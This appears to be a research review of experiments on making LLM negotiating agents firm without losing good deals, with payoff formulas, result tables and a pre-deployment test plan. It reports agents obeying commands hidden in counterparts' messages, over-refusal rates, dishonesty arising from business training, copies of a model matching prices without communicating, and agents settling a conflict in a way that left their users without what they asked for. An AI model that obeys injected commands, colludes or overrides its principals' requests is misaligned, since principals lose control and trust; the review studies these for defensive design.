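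Li and Shi cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 as support from a larger system. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, found that this contributed to dishonest behavior, and dropped the training. The new model was more honest but "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating. This shows that hardening can have side effects, but the side effect here was dishonesty, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off between leaks and over-refusal.

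Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, got past the supposed frontier by rewarding a model for both goals during training. After each reply, another LLM played the counterpart and tried to work out the principal's secrets from what the agent had written. The reward was

reward = usefulness to the principal − 0.5 × information leaked.

A flat refusal leaks nothing but usually achieves nothing, so it earns about zero, while a useful reply that leaks nothing earns 1. The researchers compared the result with their own reproductions of Li and Shi's two methods, using the small model Qwen3-4B throughout.

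| Version of Qwen3-4B | Usefulness | Information leaked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.5% | 57.7% |
| Loyalty prompt from PrincipalBench | 36.2% | 51.0% |
| Distillation | 38.7% | 29.2% |
| Trained on the combined reward | 59.5% | 19.0% |

The prompt and the distillation both reduced leaks but also reduced usefulness, as Li and Shi would predict. The combined reward reduced leaks and increased usefulness. On PrincipalBench, the trained model over-refused in 11.1% of conversations, compared with 29.6% for Li and Shi's distilled model, which was twice its size. Its leak rate was 10.2%, compared with 12.0%, a difference of only two conversations in 108, so nearly all of the improvement was in over-refusal.

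The frontier therefore looks like a limit of particular methods. However, Huang and colleagues used an LLM to judge the usefulness of each reply separately and did not count completed deals. An agent could write useful, discreet replies and still lose a deal by holding out too long.

Liu did count deals, and his results also suggest that a narrower instruction can protect an agent while losing fewer of them. Some of his counterparts hid commands in their messages, such as an order to disclose a passport number. Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 57% of these commands with an ordinary prompt and 10% with the stern prompt, which lost so many deals. With the checklist of duties, which lost far fewer deals and includes an instruction to distrust commands in a counterpart's messages, it obeyed 20%. Two repeat runs with the ordinary prompt gave 46% and 47%, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

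### Where a negotiator differs from a chatbot

The acceptance threshold is calculated as if the agent could only accept or refuse. A chatbot can sometimes answer part of a question, but a negotiator can nearly always propose another price, which changes the threshold. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the bicycle's frame is cracked. Accepting at the original price would lose the principal 5 on average. If the seller takes 10 less, a good deal gains 30 and a bad one loses 70, so the threshold rises to 30% and the principal can expect to gain 5. (This assumes that the seller's agreement is not itself a sign of a cracked frame.) The agent could also ask for an inspection, which may save the deal without a lower price.

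Refusing an acceptable offer may also be the right move, because the next offer may be better. If the agent expects to gain V on average by refusing and bargaining on, it should accept only when

q < (G − V) / (G + L).

With V = 10, the threshold in the bicycle example falls from 20% to 10%. If V is above 20, the agent should refuse even when it is sure that the frame is sound. The final-offer example was a case of this kind, where the gain from refusing depended on the chance of a bluff. In some of Liu's scenarios, a counterpart calls its offer final and then improves it after two firm rejections. A test of over-refusal counts every refusal of an acceptable offer as an error. In a negotiation, that would penalize an agent for getting its principal a better price, so an evaluator should instead count the deals that never happen.

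Counterparts also adapt to an agent's rules, as people who attack chatbots adapt to their defenses. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned their classifiers after finding new kinds of attack that got past the old ones. But in a negotiation, honest counterparts have reason to adapt too. For example, a seller might open higher against a buyer's agent that always refuses the first offer. The refusals then gain the buyer nothing, although they may have worked well against the sellers in the original test.

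Over-refusals and lost deals also harm different people. A chatbot's over-refusals harm its users, who can complain or switch to a rival. When a buyer's agent is overcautious, the seller loses a sale too, but has no say in how the buyer sets up the agent. Suppose the seller would also gain 20 from a good bicycle deal. Counting that gain, but not what a dishonest seller makes from a bad deal, raises the threshold for refusing from 20% to 40/120, or 33%. When the chance of a bad deal is between those two figures, the buyer does better to refuse, even though buyers and honest sellers together would do better if the agent accepted. Commercial pressure against lost deals is therefore probably weaker than against over-refusal in chatbots.

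### Good deals that look suspicious

Testing on harmless cases as well as attacks is still sound advice despite these differences, but harmless cases are harder to build for a negotiator. A reader can tell that a question about a frozen program is harmless, but can't tell whether a failed negotiation was a lost deal without knowing both sides' hidden reservation prices. The experimenter therefore has to set both prices, as in TERMS-Bench.

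The good deals also have to resemble bad ones, as the safe questions in XSTest sound dangerous. They might involve a seller whose final price really is final, a buyer with a real deadline, or a bargaining range only a few dollars wide. An agent could pass a much easier test, such as sharing a sourdough recipe whenever asked, and still lose every deal with an honest seller who won't go lower.

PrincipalBench can count a lost deal as a success. In the Honda Civic case, the agent passes if it keeps countering above $12,000 without revealing that the owner has a minimum. The owner would accept $12,000 from a serious buyer who has walked away from other cars. If such a buyer offers $12,000 and leaves when the agent asks for more, an agent that kept the minimum secret still passes, although the owner lost a sale she would have accepted.

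## How can firmness be set against deal quality?

A rule that protects an agent against a swindler does not help against an honest seller and can cause a standoff with another hardened agent. A principal therefore needs at least a rough idea of whom the agent will negotiate with before adjusting its rules.

### The mix of counterparts

Suppose a firm can choose between a soft and a hardened version of its agent. These invented figures are each version's average gain per negotiation.

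| Counterpart | Soft agent | Hardened agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 50 | 48 |
| Exploiter | 10 | 35 |
| Hardened agent | 30 | 0 |

If a share e of counterparts are exploiters, a share h are hardened agents and the rest are honest,

soft agent's expected gain = 50 − 40e − 20h

hardened agent's expected gain = 48 − 13e − 48h.

Hardening is therefore worthwhile only if 27e > 2 + 28h. If no counterparts are hardened, more than 7.4% of them must be exploiters for hardening to be worthwhile. If 20% are exploiters, hardening is no longer worthwhile once more than about 12% of counterparts are hardened.

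The first principal to harden in that market raises its expected gain from 42 to 45.4, but each one that follows increases h for the others. If principals keep switching as long as doing so raises their own expected gain, they stop when h reaches about 12%. Soft and hardened agents then both have an expected gain of 39.6, which is less than the 42 that soft agents had before anyone hardened.

The share of hardened agents may also jump instead of rising gradually, because copies of one model behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run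 on different models. But if most of a firm's suppliers use the same vendor, a change to that vendor's default could raise h from 5% to 40% overnight. A hardened agent, previously the better choice, would then earn about 8 less per negotiation than a soft one.

### Safety margin and pace of concession

A safety margin stops the least valuable deals first, so its size should depend on the likely width of the bargaining range, not on the price alone. Few experiments vary the margin by itself. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from a simulated freight market where shippers and carriers bargain over the price of moving a load. Nine kinds of program competed on each side, and every program had six turns per negotiation.

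One simple program, R, keeps a margin above its floor for most of the negotiation, then accepts any offer that meets the floor on its last turn. As a carrier, R found work in 93% to 94% of negotiations, among the highest rates of the nine, but it lost an average of $19 to $62 per negotiation, depending on the market.

The floor allowed these losses because it was 7.5% below the route's reference price, and the tournament scored any deal below the reference price as worse than no deal. On a $2,000 route, R could accept $1,850 and score −$150, while a carrier that made no deal would have scored zero. Dropping the cushion at the end is safe only if the remaining limit is the principal's true reservation price.

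The pace of concession can add a margin that nobody chose. R makes each concession half as large as the one before. A seller that opens at 100, comes down by 10 and then keeps halving its steps will ask 90, 85, 82.5 and 81.25, but never less than 80. If every step is r times the previous one,

largest total concession = first step / (1 − r).

With a floor of 60, this seller has a hidden margin of 20. To get close to its floor, it would need either a first step of 20 or a separate rule for accepting offers below its own asking price. R has such a rule.

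Slower concessions do not reliably get better prices either, as the nearly rigid agents in TERMS-Bench showed. A variant of R in the freight market conceded up to 50% faster when its other negotiations looked unpromising. It lost $22 per negotiation in the balanced market, compared with R's $46, and found work about as often. But the variant also used a different rule for accepting offers, so its faster concessions may not explain the smaller loss.

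### Patience as a setting

Of the settings, patience has the clearest effect on price. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, buyers took 80.6% of the surplus if the prompts gave the buyer a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller a less patient 0.4, and 46.1% if the factors were reversed. In the core experiment, patience accounted for 90% of the variation the design could explain in how the surplus was divided.

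The agreement rate stayed between 98.0% and 99.4% across the four combinations of patience in that experiment. Prompting an agent to be patient therefore got it a better price while losing almost no deals. None of the tough prompts described so far clearly achieved both.

The factor in the prompt doesn't have to match how much the principal actually loses from delay. To find the best setting, Liang and Xu kept the counterpart's factor at 0.9, set the agent's to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and calculated the payoff using the principal's actual loss from delay.

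| Principal's real discount factor | Best prompt for a seller | Best prompt for a buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 for all nine models | 0.9 for four models, a lower value for five |
| 0.7 | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

A seller can thus usually start from 0.9, but a buyer has to test its own model. With a real factor of 0.9, GPT-5-mini earned 234 more as a buyer when the prompt said 0.7, in a game where the two sides had about 1,560 to share on average. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller in new negotiations, because choosing the best of three settings after seeing the results favors lucky runs, and each setting had only 15 runs per condition.

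The test changed only one side's prompt. If both principals write 0.9, neither gains an advantage, and that combination had the lowest agreement rate and took the longest. The agents also knew each other's patience for certain, whereas a counterpart in a real market has to decide whether to believe "we are in no hurry".

### Manner and trust

The MIT tournament favored a warm manner combined with firm aims. A principal worried about manipulation could go further and let the agents exchange only numbers. When Liang and Xu did this, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible surplus the agents captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Lost deals roughly tripled, though from a very low level. The losses would probably be greater in a contract with many terms, where agents need to explain their priorities.

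A general instruction to be more skeptical is a poor safeguard, because agents can fail by trusting too much or too little. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. In another test, groups of four agents could find the right answer only if they listened to the one member who knew certain facts. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. More suspicion would help an agent resist the lying scout, but it would also make a group more likely to dismiss the member whose facts it needed. An agent should therefore trust a supplier whose earlier claims proved true more than a stranger, and it should give an invoice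 more weight than a plea.

### Training a firmer agent

A tough prompt tells a model to be firm but does not show it when firmness loses a deal. Training can, by letting the model negotiate thousands of times and rewarding the results. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* did this with a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. It practiced on 802 Amazon products against a seller running on the same model. For a completed deal,

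reward = (buyer's budget − price) / (size of the gap between budget and seller's cost).

The buyer earned 0 for a failed negotiation and −1 for an offer above its budget, so it gained nothing by accepting a deal it should have refused or by holding out too long.

In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer made lower and lower opening offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, these offers were so low that sellers kept refusing, conversations dragged on and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point. After losing these deals, the buyer learned to open somewhat higher, and the agreement rate recovered. Its opening offers fell again after round 30, but this time about 90% of negotiations still succeeded.

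One negotiation over a bottle of cologne shows how training changed the buyer's style. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model offered $50, disclosed its limit and paid the full $56. The trained model offered $10, then $25, then $30, bluffing "I can go no higher," and bought the cologne for $30.

The researchers then tested the trained buyer on 128 new products. Some of the sellers were told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to yield. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the strongest untrained model in the comparison, faced the same sellers.

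| Seller | Trained buyer: agreement | Reward | Bargained ratio | GPT-5.4: agreement | Reward | Bargained ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 0.766 | 0.839 | 91.8% | 0.402 | 0.438 |
| Begging | 76.6% | 0.695 | 0.699 | 89.3% | 0.380 | 0.419 |
| Insulting | 73.2% | 0.499 | 0.501 | 63.7% | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| Unyielding | 40.0% | 0.117 | 0.133 | 6.6% | 0.026 | 0.034 |
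| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.408 | 0.408 | 91.4% | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The bargained ratio is the buyer's share of the surplus. The researchers define it over completed deals only, but several of these rewards would then be impossibly high given how many deals were completed, so the hostile-seller figures probably count failed negotiations as zero. Their main text also gives GPT-5.4 lower scores than the appendix figures used here, with a reward of 0.126 and a ratio of 0.139 against the insulting seller, and a reward of −0.001 and a ratio of 0.016 against the unyielding one. The trained buyer leads on either set of figures.

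The trained buyer earned a higher reward than the GPT-5.4 buyer against every seller, but it did not always close more deals. It closed more with insulting and unyielding sellers, and fewer with begging sellers and with GPT-5.4 as the seller. A quarter of its negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller ended without a deal. If failures count as zero, subtracting the buyer's share from the agreement rate gives the seller's share, about 0.34 of the surplus against the trained buyer and 0.73 against the GPT-5.4 buyer. With the trained buyer, the principal therefore got 0.23 more and the seller got 0.39 less, a combined loss of 0.16, but the reward did not account for the seller's losses.

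The best evidence for training is the comparison with the same model before training. Agreement rose from 73% to 92% with ordinary sellers, from 59% to 77% with begging ones, from 35% to 73% with insulting ones and from under 1% to 40% with unyielding ones, while the price improved in every case. The untrained model was a weak bargainer that often exceeded its budget, so it had a lot of room to improve. The experiment also didn't test the untrained model with a tough prompt, which would have been the most direct comparison.

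A principal that also cares about the pair's total can add the seller's share to the reward with a weight w. In a sale where only the price is open, a completed deal then earns

w + (1 − w) × buyer's share.

The first term works as a bonus for reaching agreement. It must apply only to deals within the buyer's limit, or the model would learn to accept bad ones.

### What walking away costs

How firm an agent should be also depends on what each side can do if the talks fail. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100, a seller asks 80, and the buyer's agent could hold out for 76. If nobody else sells the good, accepting earns 20 and holding out earns either 24 or nothing, so holding out needs at least an 83% chance of success to be worthwhile. If another seller offers the same good for 85, the buyer still earns 15 when the talks fail, and a 56% chance is enough. A seller with other buyers is less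 likely to lower the price, which weakens the case for holding out.

The freight tournament tested this by changing how many programs were on each side. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers they had reached a deal with, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier and carriers the best-paying shipper. One market was balanced, with nine of each, and the other two had only seven on one side.

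The contrast is clearest between the carriers RL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, and OPT, which calculated its best offer at each turn.

| Market | RL found work | RL's average margin | OPT found work | OPT's average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 62% | $90 | 79% | $80 |
| Carriers scarce | 84% | $142 | 87% | $79 |
| Shippers scarce | 16% | $41 | 76% | $75 |

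When carriers were scarce, RL earned more than any of its eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, it got a load in only 16% of negotiations. It made about $255 per load, compared with OPT's $99, but its average over all negotiations was little more than half of OPT's.

Most of the work that RL missed went to other carriers. Judging by the match rates, about 6.1 of the seven shippers found a carrier in a typical negotiation. RL's principal therefore lost far more money than the market lost in surplus.

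A second version, RL2, was trained against rival carriers. It found work at least 92% of the time in every market but earned only $29 to $36. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the information it received in training and in the tournament. Its reward may also have contributed. An impasse earned −0.5 in training, while winning a load at the worst permitted price earned 0, which gave RL2 a strong incentive to accept almost any price. Too large a bonus for agreement can cause the same problem.

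The prices were synthetic, the programs did not adapt during the tournament, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software. The dollar amounts don't show what to expect in real freight. But a principal can still apply the basic lesson by basing the highest price the agent may accept on current alternatives, and updating it as soon as another supplier gives a new quote.

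### Ways out of a standoff

Better settings will not prevent every standoff, because the counterpart's settings also affect the outcome. Some mechanisms can rescue a deal after both sides have stopped making concessions, but a counterpart that knows about them may exploit them.

A planned last concession lets an agent hold its position until the final round and then accept any offer that meets the principal's true reservation price. In the failed road negotiation, this rule would have given the human drivers' agent the free 35% of the road instead of the 22% it got from the formula. The agent must know which round is last, and its limit must be right, as R's losses show.

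The counterpart also must not be able to count on the concession. In the game over 100, if a flexible agent knew that the firm agent would give way at the end, it would demand 70 and wait instead of taking 30. If the firm agent gives way only with probability c, waiting yields 70c on average, which is less than 30 as long as c is below 43%. Two firm agents that each give way at random 40% of the time would still reach a deal in 64% of their standoffs, because a deal fails only when both hold out.

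In a neutral proposal, a program outside the negotiation names a price, such as the average of recent sales, and the deal goes through only if both agents privately say yes. An agent that says yes gives nothing away, because a counterpart that says no never learns the answer. The program must not calculate the price from limits that the agents report, or both will misstate them in their own favor. The price also has to fall between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. When cost and value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 falls in that range for half of the feasible deals, which account for 75% of the surplus. One drawback is that a seller who expects a proposal of 78 has no reason to accept 76 beforehand.

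AI agents have occasionally invented a neutral procedure for themselves. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. A LessWrong post about the research, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, quotes a case where the agents agreed to a performance contest and the losers gave up the codebase. The losers' users didn't get what they had asked for, so principals should decide in advance whether their agents may agree to such procedures.

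Safe Pareto improvements (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) change the agents' instructions so that no party ends up worse off, however the conflict would have gone, and at least one may end up better off. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested one kind, the *surrogate goal*, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's agent leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted, and if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's reputation is unharmed.

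The substitute threat has to be as burdensome for Alice as the original, the agent has to give in to it exactly as often, and Alice has to believe that it will. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless substitute. Bob can give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this changes how the agent behaves towards people who ignore the arrangement.

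It is hard to get an LLM to treat both threats alike, because a model that knows the substitute threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it. Oesterheld and colleagues compared several methods on 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the goal in the prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning or a three-prompt procedure, in which the first prompt detects the substitute threat, the second translates it into the original threat, and the third responds without seeing the substitute. The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects.

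A surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation less harmful but doesn't make failure less likely. It could help when a customer threatens to post false reviews. In an ordinary sale, where the only harm from an impasse is the missed surplus, there is no threat to redirect.

Rescuing only some standoffs can also encourage more principals to harden their agents. In the invented market with 20% exploiters, suppose hardened agents got 20 from each other instead of 0. Principals would then gain by hardening until hardened agents made up about 42% of counterparts, and everyone's expected payoff would be 33.5 instead of 39.6. If hardened agents got 48 from each other, every non-exploiter would harden and expect 45.4, above the original 42. A device that rescues nearly every standoff is therefore much more valuable than one that rescues a few.

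### A test before deployment

A firm can test the effect of a hardening measure by running the agent with and without it on the same model, goods and random draws. The firm sets both sides' reservation prices so that some cases have a wide bargaining range, some have a range of only a few dollars, and some have none. Each version of the agent then negotiates with three kinds of counterpart.

| Counterpart | How it behaves | Results that argue against the measure |
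| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiter | Bluffs, invents deadlines, pleads, asks for the limit | Bad deals do not fall, or the principal's surplus does not rise |
| Honest agent | Makes true final offers and states real deadlines | Lost deals rise |
| Copy of the agent | Has the same model, prompt and limits | Standoffs appear, or both sides' surplus falls |

For every row, the tester reports the share of feasible deals lost, the share of agreements bad for the principal, and the surplus each side received, counting failed negotiations as zero. When the counterpart is an exploiter, the tester should report its surplus separately, because an exploiter's smaller profit is no reason to make the agent less firm.

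Testing an agent against a copy of itself helps find standoffs but is a poor guide to prices. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus about evenly with itself, but took 66.7% as a buyer from other companies' flagship models. Copies may also cooperate in ways that different models would not. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, they matched each other's prices to the penny even when they had no way to communicate. The test should therefore include at least one agent from another vendor.

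When lost deals are rare, a test needs many negotiations to detect an increase. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of lost deals from 1.5% to 4.5%, it needs about 500 negotiations per version for each kind of counterpart. Using the same random draws for both versions can reduce that number.

Testers also need to separate refusals from technical failures, because average payoff alone can make a program that rarely answers in time look like a good negotiator. In the freight tournament, the language model deepseek-r1:70b found work only 2.5% of the time because its replies kept exceeding a 90-second limit on the researchers' computer. As a carrier, it still scored significantly better than R, because doing nothing earned zero and R's deals lost money.

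Finally, the firm can weight the results by the shares of exploiters, honest agents and hardened agents it expects to meet, as in the invented market. It should repeat the calculation with higher and lower shares, because a measure that is worthwhile only when exploiters make up 20% of counterparts is risky if the true figure could be 5%. If a major vendor changes its default agent, the firm has reason to run the tests again.
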